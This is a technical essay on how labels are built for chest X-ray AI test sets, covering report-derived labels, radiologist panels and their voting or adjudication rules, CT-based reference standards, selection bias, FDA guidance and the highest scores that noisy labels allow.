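PadChest-GR is rather small for testing CheXpert's five findings. The counts below include subtypes, and an image with two subtypes of the same finding counts twice.

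| Finding | PadChest, all studies | PadChest-GR, images |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 6,959 | 263 |
| Cardiomegaly | 10,527 | 498 |
| Consolidation | 2,106 | 44 |
| Oedema | 1,515 | None |
| Pleural effusion | 8,593 | 217 |

Oedema is missing because Coelho de Castro and colleagues left out all the differential diagnoses. They also sorted the findings into 24 broader groups, whose names can be misleading. The "pleural effusion" group includes 191 images with a blunted angle between the diaphragm and the ribs, nearly as many as the 208 with the plain label "pleural effusion". Either fluid or old scarring can cause blunting.

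### The CXR-LT 2026 challenge

*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which competitors trained models on 142,928 PadChest images with report-derived labels. The first task covered 30 categories, with 1,620 PadChest-GR images for development and 1,400 for the final test. The second task covered six findings for which the models had seen no training labels. It used 200 PadChest-GR images for development, and another 305 for the test, along with 79 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

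Each positive test label for the PadChest-GR images started as a sentence in an Alicante report, as the training labels did, and then passed the PadChest-GR review. One radiologist matched PadChest-GR's categories to those of the competition, and nobody read the images afresh. The organisers present the test labels as the work of radiologists and as more reliable than labels from reports, but this needs qualifying for these images. A model that has learned what the radiologists in Alicante tend to mention will probably do better on these labels than on labels that readers made from scratch.

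In the training labels, any category without a positive PadChest label counts as negative. Some abnormal images have no positive label because their findings fall outside the 30 categories, and Dong and colleagues warn users not to treat these images as normal. The second task's six findings include infarction (lung tissue that has died for lack of blood), but none of its 305 PadChest-GR test images shows it, while 245 show scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine.

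Radiologists did reread the NIH images. The organisers screened reports for the six findings and selected 159 candidate images. Two radiologists, each with five years' experience, then read these independently. Both saw at least one of the findings on 30 images, neither did on 76, and they disagreed on 53. A third radiologist, with 21 years' experience, reviewed those 53 and confirmed 49. The test set consists of the 30 images on which both radiologists saw a finding and the 49 confirmed by the third.

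So one of the first two readers had seen none of the six findings on 62% of the images in this test set. The two readers' positive agreement over the 159 candidates was 2 × 30 / (2 × 30 + 53) = 0.53. Dong and colleagues suggest that the selection favoured clear, typical cases, which may be partly why all the models had higher average precision on the NIH images than on those from PadChest-GR. But the readers disagreed on so many images that many of them were probably not clear.

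### Do report labels match what readers see?

The NIH screening is also a small test of reports as a source of labels. Of 159 images whose reports suggested a finding, only half had a confirmed finding. The screening may have been deliberately loose, so this is not a general error rate for report labels. The result is consistent with the larger comparison from Cambridge, in which many positive report labels were negative on the image.

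Irvin and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for CheXpert. They scored the labels their software extracted from the reports against the majority vote of the five-reader panel, as they would score another reader's labels. Because the software can mark a finding as "uncertain", they plotted two points for each finding, a lower bound called LabelL and an upper bound called LabelU.

One way to calculate such bounds is to count every uncertain label as wrong for the lower bound and right for the upper bound. Suppose the panel marks consolidation as present on 20 of 100 studies, and the labels from the reports are as follows.

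| Panel's vote | Report positive | Report uncertain | Report negative or blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present (20) | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Absent (80) | 4 | 8 | 68 |

Counting every uncertain label as right gives a sensitivity of 16/20 = 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 4/80 = 0.05. Counting every one as wrong gives 10/20 = 0.50 and 12/80 = 0.15. The first pair is an upper bound that nobody using the labels could reach without knowing the panel's answer for each uncertain study. A model that does better than this bound agrees with the panel more closely than the report labels could under any treatment of the uncertain ones.

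The distance between the bounds depends on how often radiologists hedge. In CheXpert's training set, consolidation is uncertain on 12.8% of studies and positive on 6.8%, so its bounds should be far apart. Pleural effusion is uncertain on 5.0% and positive on 40.3%, so its bounds should be much closer together.

Labels from reports can disagree with a panel because the software mislabelled the report or because the report differs from what the panel saw. Software error seems to be the smaller problem in CheXpert. When Irvin and colleagues checked the software against radiologists' coding of 1,000 reports, its F1 for detecting mentions was at least 0.97 for each of the five main findings. Its F1 for detecting expressions of uncertainty was lower, ranging from 0.71 for pleural effusion to 0.94 for atelectasis.

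*VisualCheXbert* compared labels that radiologists, rather than software, assigned from reports with labels that radiologists assigned from the matching X-rays. The two sets differed substantially. The researchers then trained a language model to predict, from a report's text, what an image-reading model had found on the X-ray. The language model's labels agreed with the radiologists' image labels better than an ordinary report labeller's did, by 0.14 in average F1, and also better than the radiologists' report labels did.

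So part of the mismatch is systematic, and software can learn to correct for it. For example, a report that describes heart failure makes an enlarged heart likely even if the radiologist never mentions its size. Such labels are useful for training but poor for testing, because they reproduce the biases of the image model that supplied the training signal, and other models with similar biases would score too high.

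The 2025 check, in which two radiologists often rejected the public labels of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, is harder to interpret. The radiologists marked whether they agreed with existing labels, a format that usually raises agreement because people tend to accept plausible suggestions. But the class names may have lowered it. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* uses six classes, one of which is CheXpert's "lung lesion", renamed "lung cancer" on a consultant radiologist's advice. A radiologist who sees a harmless-looking nodule could accept "lung lesion" and reject "lung cancer".

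In its PadChest experiments, the same paper treated any label containing "mass" or "nodule" as lung cancer. Taken literally, this rule would include "pseudonodule", PadChest's term for shadows that only look like nodules, such as a nipple's.

Some of the disagreement comes from extraction errors. The paper reproduces a MIMIC-CXR report in which the radiologist found no consolidation to suggest pneumonia, but the software labelled the image positive for pneumonia. A radiologist who rejects that label is correcting the software, not disagreeing with the colleague who wrote the report. The check can't separate such corrections from disagreements with the report, so its low agreement rate is better treated as a warning about the public labels than as a measure of how far reports differ from images.

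### What report labels are good for

The most obvious advantage of taking labels from reports is scale. Having five radiologists read the 27,593 studies in PadChest's manual subset would take about 138,000 readings. Rare findings are also almost impossible to collect without reports. PadChest has 14 studies with the Chilaiditi sign, in which a loop of bowel lies between the liver and the diaphragm. A random sample of 500 PadChest studies, the size of CheXpert's test set, would contain 0.06 of them on average.

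The radiologist who wrote the report may also have known more than any panel, from the patient's history, earlier X-rays or a side view. A panel that sees one frontal image may vote against a small effusion that the report correctly records because it was clear on the side view. An X-ray alone cannot settle whether a patient has pneumonia, so the report may be closer to the truth than the verdict of five readers without any history. But Bustos and colleagues point out that hospital radiologists do not always get the clinical details either.

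Which labels to use therefore depends on what the test is for. If a model is meant to draft reports, what radiologists would have written, including what they would have left out, is a sensible standard. If it is meant to detect everything visible on an image, scoring it against report labels will count some of its correct detections as false alarms, especially for devices, old scars and small areas of atelectasis. Report labels are also a weak basis for claims about absolute accuracy, because a developer cannot tell from the labels alone how many of a model's apparent errors are errors in the labels.

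Report labels are somewhat safer for comparing models, provided that the label errors affect all the models alike. This is doubtful when one model was trained on reports from the same hospital. That model will have learned which findings the hospital's radiologists leave out, and it will score higher on the test for leaving them out too.

The NIH set in CXR-LT 2026 is a reasonable compromise for rare findings. A search of the reports supplies candidate images, and radiologists then check whether the finding is visible. This removes false positives from the reports but does not correct omissions. If the original radiologist overlooked a goitre or did not think it worth mentioning, the image never becomes a candidate, so the test measures sensitivity only on cases that were already reported. To estimate how many were missed, radiologists would also need to read a random sample of the images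 whose reports do not mention the finding.

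## How many readers to use and how to settle their disagreements

CheXpert's validation labels come from three readers and its test labels from five. How much the two extra readers add depends on how good each reader is. Suppose that the evidence in an image supports one answer better than the other, and that each reader gives the better-supported answer with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A majority of three gives that answer if all three readers do, or exactly two:

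0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The same sum for five readers, with five, four or three of them in favour, comes to 0.942.

| Probability for each reader | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 0.8 | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.6 | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 0.4 | 35.2% | 31.7% |

If each reader has a 60% chance of labeling an image correctly, the majority vote of five readers is still wrong on nearly a third of images, and reaching 90% accuracy takes about 40 readers. If each reader's chance is below 50%, a larger panel does worse than a small one, because most readers give the wrong answer. When the panel's label is wrong, the benchmark counts a model's correct reading as an error.

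Subtle findings can easily fall into this range. *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) describes a Google project in which radiologists detected about 79% of the pneumothoraces in one set of images but only 52% in another. If three independent readers each detected 52%, a majority vote would raise that only to 53%.

Real panels gain less accuracy than the table suggests because readers' errors are not independent. Radiologists have similar training and look at the same overlapping shadows, so they tend to make mistakes on the same images. Suppose each reader is right with probability 0.95 on three quarters of the images and 0.35 on the hard quarter. The average is still 0.8, but a majority of three is right on only 81.5% of the images and a majority of five on 80.8%. Extra readers correct a few errors on the easy images,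 but they also outvote some correct answers on the hard ones.

Google's project found some evidence of such shared blind spots. Steiner and Shetty report that the model often identified findings that radiologists consistently missed, and vice versa.

### Two panels, the same X-rays

Duggan and colleagues tested how far panels improve on single readers. They took 1,100 frontal X-rays, one per patient, from five hospitals in India, using keywords in the reports to pick 500 that were probably abnormal and 600 that were probably normal. Nine US board-certified radiologists formed two groups, and three randomly chosen members of each group read each image, giving it two separate panels. The readers looked for six findings. For oedema, the team counted only moderate or severe cases, because readers in an earlier trial had often disagreed about whether an image showed mild oedema or none.

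The team combined each panel's answers in three ways:

- **Majority vote:** at least two of the three readers marked the finding.
- **Any reader:** one mark was enough. The paper's name for this is "maximum sensitivity".
- **Adjudication:** the three readers looked again at the images they disagreed on, one after another in random order. They could see each other's labels and written comments but not each other's names. After two rounds, a majority vote settled whatever was left.

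Krippendorff's alpha then measured how well the two panels agreed. The first column gives the agreement between two single readers, one from each group.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any reader | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Oedema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
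| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

For every finding, the majority votes of two three-reader panels agreed better than two individual readers did. But the expert panels still disagreed a good deal, with agreement reaching only 0.44 for oedema and 0.37 for nodules even under the best method for each. A developer who hired the second panel instead of the first would have had a noticeably different test set. The table has no confidence intervals, so small differences, such as 0.66 versus 0.68 for cardiomegaly, mean little.

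Adjudication clearly helped with oedema and fractures. It made no real difference for airspace opacity or pneumothorax, and agreement on nodules fell from 0.37 to 0.33. For nodules, readers could answer "hedge", which the analysis counted as "present", and the second panel hedged on many images it might otherwise have called negative. The drop is therefore partly due to how the team scored doubt, but adjudication did not resolve the disagreement about nodules.

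Discussion settled 88% of the disputes within a panel in two rounds or fewer, but the two panels still differed from each other. After adjudication, the second panel still had between 25 and 66 more positives than the first on every finding except fracture. For one possible pneumothorax, both panels discussed the case and reached opposite conclusions.

### Choosing a rule for each finding

Fractures are mainly hard to detect, and the first panel settled every dispute about one as "present". The Cambridge labels show a similar pattern. Fytas and colleagues list 25 images with a fracture after a senior radiologist settled the disagreements, while the two original readers had marked only 14 and 23. Duggan and colleagues therefore recommend the any-reader rule for fractures and, less firmly, for pneumothorax. For fractures, the rule required no discussion and gave almost the same agreement as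 adjudication.

The rule becomes risky as the panel grows, because it also counts every reader's false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show a subtle fracture, and each reader independently spots 40% of the fractures and wrongly marks 2% of the other images.

| Rule | Fractures labelled positive (of 100) | Other images labelled positive (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 35 | 1 |
| Any of three | 78 | 53 |
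| Any of five | 92 | 86 |

With five readers, nearly half of the positive labels would be wrong. A safer method is to treat a single reader's mark as a candidate and ask the other readers to look at that spot again.

Readers disagree about cardiomegaly and oedema mostly because they apply different thresholds, so the first step is to write down what counts as each finding. Duggan and colleagues show an image on which two of three readers saw no cardiomegaly until the third measured the cardiothoracic ratio and convinced them. An instruction to measure every borderline heart would probably have produced the same label without a discussion. Oedema has no such simple measurement. Discussion mostly moved disputed cases to "absent", and the second panel withdrew 33 of its 116 initial positives. The paper recommends agreed thresholds and panel consensus for both findings.

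For airspace opacity, the readers usually see the shadow but disagree about what to call it. The any-reader rule works poorly here because one reader's choice is enough to add a label. Agreement under this rule was no better than between single readers. A majority vote did as well as adjudication and costs less. The checklist should let readers choose more than one label, because 15 of the first panel's 51 disputes over opacity or oedema ended with both.

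None of the rules for settling disagreements worked well for nodules. Duggan and colleagues think a majority vote may be enough, but that the better solution may be to use another type of scan.

This experiment covers only two of CheXpert's five main findings separately, cardiomegaly and oedema. It grouped atelectasis and consolidation under airspace opacity, so a majority vote is a reasonable choice for them, though the paper doesn't report panel agreement for each. The experiment did not test pleural effusion, but small effusions probably raise the same threshold problem as mild oedema, so a written definition of the smallest amount that counts would help.

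An odd number of readers avoids ties. In *Ran Score* (2026), six thoracic radiologists labelled the text of reports, and the reference standard required four votes for a positive label. If each of six readers has a 60% chance of marking a finding that is present, at least four of them will mark it only 54% of the time. With five readers and a three-vote requirement, the figure would be 68%. The sixth reader makes the panel more likely to miss the finding because a 3-3 tie isn't enough for a positive label.

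The test builder should finalize the rules before anyone sees the model's output. Otherwise a developer can try several rules and report the one that gives the highest score.

### What the readings cost

In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018), radiologists took an average of 240 minutes to label 420 images for 14 findings, or about 34 seconds per image. The table uses that speed to estimate the time needed to label a test set of 500 images for a single finding. It assumes that three readers would be unanimous on 70% of the images and split 2-1 on the rest, so any two of them would disagree on 20%.

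| Method | Readings | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, and a third where they disagree | 1,100 | 10 |
| Majority of three | 1,500 | 14 |
| Three readers, then two rounds of discussion on the 2-1 images | 2,400 | 23 |
| Majority of five | 2,500 | 24 |

The first method gives the same labels as a majority vote of three, provided the third reader works without seeing the first two answers, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. But when the first two readers agree, there is no record of whether the full vote would have been 3-0 or 2-1. A test builder who wants to report vote splits or reader agreement needs every reader to read every image.

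In this example, discussion takes about as much work as adding two readers, and probably more in practice, because writing comments takes longer than ticking boxes. With a long checklist, the readers will disagree about something on most images, and discussion can require up to nine readings per image (three at the start and three in each of two rounds), or 4,500 for the whole set. So it makes sense to reserve discussion for the findings where it helps, such as oedema, and to use votes for the others.

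### When one reader sways the others

A discussion can also make a panel less reliable. Suppose two junior radiologists always defer to a senior colleague who gives the better-supported answer 80% of the time. The panel's final answers will all look unanimous, but they will be right 80% of the time, the same as one reader, instead of the 89.6% that three independent votes from equally accurate readers would reach.

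Both Google teams hid the readers' names for this reason. Steiner and Shetty say they wanted to avoid bias from personality and seniority. Duggan and colleagues also randomized the order of the readers in every round so that the same person didn't always comment first. These precautions keep rank out of the discussion, though one reader can still argue more stubbornly than the rest.

Other panels deliberately give senior readers more power. *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes the labels on 3,000 test images from two Vietnamese hospitals as the consensus of five radiologists. Three read each image independently, then two with more experience reviewed those readings, discussed them with each other and decided the final labels. These two could presumably overrule all three first readers. CheXpert's "consensus" of five was a simple vote, so the same phrase can describe different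 procedures.

The senior reviewers may well have been right more often than a majority vote would have been. But Nguyen and colleagues published only the final labels for the test images, so users cannot check how often the reviewers overruled the majority. For the 15,000 training images, they published all three independent readings with an identifier for each reader. Any panel that holds discussions should keep the first, independent answers, because they show how much the readers disagreed before they talked and whether one person's first answer nearly always became the label.

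### Weighting readers by their accuracy

A majority vote counts all readers equally, even if one is much better than the others. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each reader's accuracy from the readers' answers alone and weights the votes accordingly.

Suppose a finding is present on 20% of images. Reader A has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, while readers B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.80. On one image, A answers "present" and the other two answer "absent". A majority vote would label the image negative.

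The weighted calculation starts with the odds before anyone has looked at the image, 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. For each answer, it then multiplies the odds by the probability of that answer if the finding is present, divided by its probability if the finding is absent.

- A's "present" gives 0.90/0.05 = 18.
- B's "absent" gives 0.40/0.80 = 0.5.
- C's "absent" also gives 0.5.

The final odds are 0.25 × 18 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.125, which is a probability of 1.125/2.125 = 0.53, so the label becomes positive by a small margin.

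In practice, nobody knows the readers' accuracy in advance, so the method usually starts with the majority votes as provisional labels and calculates each reader's sensitivity and specificity against them. It uses these figures to calculate the probability that each image is positive, as above, and then uses the probabilities to re-estimate each reader's sensitivity and specificity. An image with a probability of 0.53 counts as 0.53 of a positive and 0.47 of a negative. The method repeats these two calculations until the numbers stop changing.

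The main weakness is that the standard version assumes the readers make independent errors. If B and C trained together and both overlook faint fractures, their agreement looks like evidence that the bone is intact. The method may then count A's correct marks as false alarms and give A less weight. Estimates from few images are also imprecise. With only 30 positive images, a measured sensitivity of 0.90 is compatible with true values from about 0.74 to 0.97, even if the labels are certain. Weighting is more trustworthy when a test builder can estimate each reader's accuracy on a separate set of images with answers from CT.

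### When the whole panel is wrong

All these methods combine opinions about the same image. If a small tumour is not visible on the X-ray, a hundred radiologists will agree that they see nothing, and the label will be wrong about the patient. Finding such errors requires evidence from outside the image.

*Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) studied 5,887 people from the health-screening centres of three Korean hospitals who had an X-ray and a CT scan within a month of each other. Three radiologists, working mainly from the CT scans, identified 618 people with an abnormality that needed follow-up. Three other radiologists then looked at the X-rays of those 618 people, and in 213 cases (34%) none of the three saw an abnormality.

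The choice of reference standard changed the score of the commercial algorithm that the team was testing, although its output stayed the same.

| What counted as positive | People | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormality found with CT | 618 | 0.77 |
| At least one of three radiologists also saw it on the X-ray | 405 | 0.84 |
| Radiologists also found it clearly visible on the X-ray | 227 | 0.87 |

The lower rows differ slightly from what an ordinary panel would produce, because the second group of radiologists read only the X-rays of people with an abnormality on CT and so could not mark anything on a healthy person.

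*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) does report false alarms. It compared a commercial AI system and one emergency physician with the CT reports of 920 patients at a Turkish hospital, all of whom had a CT scan within four hours of the X-ray. The physician called oedema on 160 X-rays, but the CT reports confirmed only 54. Across eight findings, the AI had a sensitivity of 73.0% and a specificity of 97.0%, against 62.0% and 92.5% for the physician. Both missed 22 of the 98 nodules or masses, so a patient could still have one when the two agreed there was none. One emergency physician working without any clinical history can't represent radiologists in general.

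A label from CT can also penalize a model for missing an abnormality that isn't visible on the X-ray. To address this, Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, checked whether each abnormality on CT was visible on the matching X-ray. Of 3,573 abnormalities, they judged 55.4% visible and scored two AI tools on those alone. They judged 75% of the 783 nodules not visible, but that figure includes 433 that they ruled out in advance because they were smaller than 6 mm. Of the other 350, they judged 155 (44%) not visible.

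Their readers knew what the CT showed when they judged the X-ray, and a faint smudge is much easier to see once you know there is a nodule behind it. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues acknowledge this hindsight bias and expect that it made the tools' sensitivity look lower than it would have against readers who had not seen the CT. A better design would have a second group of radiologists judge visibility without the CT, with some normal X-rays mixed in so that they can't assume an abnormality is there.

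### Who gets a CT scan

Using only patients who had a CT scan introduces selection bias, because doctors often order scans after seeing a suspicious X-ray. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and doctors reading the X-rays correctly suspect it in 60 of them. They also wrongly suspect it in 90 of the 900 healthy patients. They send 90% of the suspected cases for a CT scan, but only 10% of the others.

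| | All patients | Patients who had a CT |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, suspected on X-ray | 60 | 54 |
| Diseased, not suspected | 40 | 4 |
| Healthy, suspected on X-ray | 90 | 81 |
| Healthy, not suspected | 810 | 81 |
| Sensitivity of the X-ray reading | 60% | 93% |
| Specificity of the X-ray reading | 90% | 50% |

A researcher who looked only at the CT patients would think the doctors missed hardly anyone and raised false alarms in half of the healthy patients. The measured accuracy of a model whose readings tend to match those doctors' readings would be distorted in the same way.

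The bias can also lower the measured accuracy of a reader or a model. Doctors may order a CT because an X-ray is hard to interpret, which adds difficult images to the sample. Sicker patients also get more scans, and 75% of those in Damar and Yaman's study had at least one of the eight findings. Precision measured in such a group will be higher than in a general clinic. Damar and Yaman add that the AI's output was available in the hospital's routine system, so it may have influenced who was scanned. Kim and colleagues' study should be less affected by these problems because its participants came for health screening. Even so, people who have a CT at a screening centre may differ from those who have only an X-ray.

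Laboratory tests and follow-up cause a similar difficulty. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* (2023) used the consensus of two radiologists together with laboratory results and follow-up examinations "where applicable", so its labels are better supported for some patients than for others. If patients who looked healthy had fewer further tests, the reference standard would be better at detecting false alarms than missed disease.

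A practical compromise is to keep the panel's labels for the whole test set and report a separate result for the patients who had a CT. The first result measures how closely the model agrees with radiologists, and the second gives some idea of which findings both miss.

### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI software for radiology before companies can sell it. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends how to study detection devices, which mark suspicious areas on an image for a clinician. The guidance is not binding and does not cover triage software, which moves urgent images up the queue.

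The FDA does not set a minimum number of readers or prescribe a voting rule. It asks companies to explain why they chose their reference standard and, if it relies on clinicians' readings, to report:

- how many clinicians took part, with their qualifications and experience
- what instructions and criteria they had
- what clinical information about the patient they could see
- how the company combined their answers and dealt with disagreements

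Members of the reference panel should not also serve as readers in the study that measures the device's performance. CheXpert's test set follows the same principle. Where appropriate, the FDA also wants confidence intervals to include the uncertainty in the reference standard. An interval that accounts only for the sampling of patients leaves out the uncertainty in the panel's labels, which can be large, as Duggan and colleagues' two panels show.

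In one FDA clearance summarized by the consultancy Innolitics, the company had three radiologists with at least ten years' experience relabel images from CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and the NIH collection. The pneumothorax test set had 3,245 images, of which 2,114 (65%) were positive, so precision measured on it would be a poor guide to precision in ordinary practice. For another device, for detecting pleural effusion and free air in the abdomen, Innolitics reports that two radiologists set the reference standard and a third stepped in when they disagreed.

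In October 2025 Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some radiology AI from this review. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency refused in April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring devices after they go on sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* adds that, according to the agency, having one cleared device does not show that a company is competent to develop the next.

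## Calculating the highest score a set of labels allows

When radiologists disagree about an image, nobody can be sure of matching its label. People often confuse two ways of working out how much this lowers scores. One estimates what a typical radiologist would score against the panel, and the other estimates what a model would score if it always gave the answer most radiologists would give. The model's score is higher by 17 points in the example below.

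### What a typical radiologist would score

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* bases its formulas on one quantity, p, the probability that a reader agrees with the panel's majority. If four of five panel members gave the same answer, the paper assumes that any similarly trained reader has a 0.8 chance of giving that answer.

Suppose a test set has N images, a share m of them is positive, and p is the same for every image. On average, a reader will produce:

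- mNp true positives
- mN(1 − p) false negatives
- (1 − m)N(1 − p) false positives
- (1 − m)Np true negatives

The correct answers add up to Np, so expected accuracy is p at any prevalence. Expected recall is also p. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and the two kinds of error add up to N(1 − p). N cancels out, which leaves:

expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

| Prevalence (m) | F1 at p = 0.5 (coin toss) | F1 at p = 0.6 | F1 at p = 0.9 |
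|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

A reader who agrees with the panel on 90% of images can have an F1 of only 0.15. Among 1,000 images with 10 positives, this reader finds 9 of the positives but also marks 99 of the 990 negatives as positive, so only 8% of the positive calls are right.

In practice p varies from image to image, so it is better to do the calculation separately for each vote split and add up the results. For cardiomegaly in CheXpert's test set, the panel split 3-2 on 142 images, split 4-1 on 196 and was unanimous on 162. A unanimous panel does not guarantee that a sixth reader would agree, so the paper uses 0.97 for those images:

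(142 × 0.6 + 196 × 0.8 + 162 × 0.97) / 500 = 0.80

The three comparison readers had an average accuracy of 0.81. Using 1 instead of 0.97 would change the expected accuracy by only one point. The choice matters more for F1 on the unanimous images, of which only six are positive. The readers scored 0.70 on these images, and the expected F1 is 0.71 using 0.97 but would be 1 using 1.

Adding up the expected counts for all 500 images gives 107 true positives, 44 false negatives and 57 false positives, for an F1 of 0.68. Putting the overall accuracy and prevalence into the formula instead gives 0.71, which is too high because the 3-2 images contain nearly half of the positives.

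The paper reports the same comparison for the other main findings:

| Finding | Positive | Expected accuracy | Readers' accuracy | Expected F1 | Readers' F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 31% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Cardiomegaly | 30% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Consolidation | 6% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Oedema | 16% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Pleural effusion | 21% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

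A model with an F1 of 0.39 for consolidation would be doing about as well as the radiologists, even though its score is far below a perfect 1.

These are averages, so a reader can beat them by luck. With the cardiomegaly splits and 500 images, chance alone would put most readers' accuracy between 0.77 and 0.83. Luck matters much more on small test sets. A reader with a p of 0.6 has a 17% chance of scoring at least 80% on 10 images, but about a 1 in 60,000 chance on 100 images.

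### Small panels overstate agreement

The calculation above takes p from the panel's own votes, which makes readers look more agreed than they are. Suppose five readers toss coins instead of looking at the image. Of the 32 equally likely outcomes, 2 are unanimous, 10 are 4-1 splits and 20 are 3-2 splits. The average share of readers on the majority side is:

(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6) / 32 = 0.69

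If five readers mark a finding as present or absent by tossing a coin, the majority label gets 69% of their votes on average, although any two of them have only a 50% chance of agreeing. The average is 75% with three readers and still 59% with 21. The majority is whichever side is larger, so its share can never fall below half. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* acknowledges that the observed majority share, p, gets closer to its true value as readers are added, but its calculations assume that five readers are enough.

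For cardiomegaly, the expected accuracy of 0.80 is essentially the average panel member's score against a majority vote that includes that member's own vote. A fairer calculation scores each member against the other four and gives half credit when those four are tied. When the panel splits 4-1 on an image, the average score is still 0.8. When it splits 3-2, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.3, because the two members in the minority score zero and the three in the majority each get half credit for a tie.

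This correction lowers the figure for cardiomegaly from 0.80 to 0.72. It gives 0.76 for atelectasis and 0.85 for oedema, which are closer than the paper's estimates to the comparison readers' 0.78 and 0.85. The corrected figures are slightly too low, because four readers make a less reliable reference than five.

That can't explain all of the gap for cardiomegaly, where the comparison readers scored 0.81. One panel member may have had an unusually strict threshold, which would help explain why only six positive labels were unanimous while 73 had four votes. Such a reader would lower agreement within the panel but have less effect on the majority vote, so outside readers could still match the vote fairly often. The close match between 0.80 and 0.81 may therefore be partly a coincidence.

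The paper also tests its formulas on about 200,000 mammograms, but this is much weaker evidence. No independent reader was available, so the researchers simulated one by drawing answers from the same doctors' labels that had set the reference standard, which meant the simulated reader was bound to match the prediction.

### What a perfect predictor of expert opinion would score

Suppose that on every image, 80% of radiologists would give one answer and 20% the other. By the majority-vote calculation used earlier for panel size, a panel of five would choose the more popular answer on 94% of images. A model that always gives the more popular answer would therefore score 94%.

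A single radiologist gives the popular answer on only 80% of images. Against the panel, this radiologist scores slightly less than that, because the panel is sometimes on the unpopular side too:

0.8 × 0.942 + 0.2 × 0.058 = 0.77

Pooling several radiologists' answers closes part of the gap.

| Who answers | Score against a panel of five |
|---|---|
| One radiologist | 77% |
| Majority of three other radiologists | 85% |
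| Majority of five other radiologists | 89% |
| Model that always gives the popular answer | 94% |

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, use this comparison to define a model's "rater equivalence" as the smallest number of readers whose combined answers have a higher expected score than the model. In this example, a model that scored 87% would have a rater equivalence of five.

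They also argue that it is usually better to score a model against one reader at a time and average the results than to score it against a majority vote, particularly when mistakes on obvious cases matter more than mistakes on borderline ones. Scored against individual readers, the model in the example gets 80% and a single radiologist gets 68%. Both scores are lower than they were against the majority vote, but the model still has a clear lead.

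A similar estimate is possible for cardiomegaly if the vote splits in CheXpert reflect the opinions of radiologists in general. A new panel of five would choose the original majority's answer on 68% of the 3-2 images, 94% of the 4-1 images and nearly all the unanimous ones. A model that always gave that answer would have an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for the comparison readers. The true limit is probably below 0.89, because the splits overstate agreement.

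AUC has a similar limit, which Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, show how to calculate. Take two random images whose chances of getting a positive label are a and b. The best a model can do is to give the higher score to the image with the higher chance. It will still be wrong if that image happens to get a negative label and the other a positive one. The probability of this is the smaller of a(1 − b) and b(1 − a). Only pairs with one positive and one negative label count towards AUC, and these make up 2m(1 − m) of all pairs, so:

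highest AUC = 1 − [average over all pairs of the smaller of a(1 − b) and b(1 − a)] / [2m(1 − m)]

Suppose half the images have a 90% chance of a positive label and the other half a 10% chance, and a model ranks them by that chance. If two images come from different halves, the probability that only the lower-ranked one is labeled positive is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If they come from the same half, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.05. Half of all labels are positive (m = 0.5), so the probability that two labels differ, 2m(1 − m), is 0.5. The highest AUC is therefore 1 − 0.05/0.5 = 0.90. No model can exceed this on average unless it has advance information about which labels will be wrong.

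The formula gives about 0.94 for the cardiomegaly votes, which is again too high because the panel is small. Ushio and colleagues also describe a way to correct distorted probabilities using an additional set of yes-or-no labels.

### Does agreement between readers cap a model's score?

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test many researchers' assumption that a model cannot agree with readers more than the readers agree with each other. Each item had one numerical value, and a higher value made an annotator more likely to answer "yes". Two simulated annotators used the same probabilities but answered independently. The researchers trained a simple model on 1,000 items, half labelled by each annotator, and tested it on 100 more that both had labelled.

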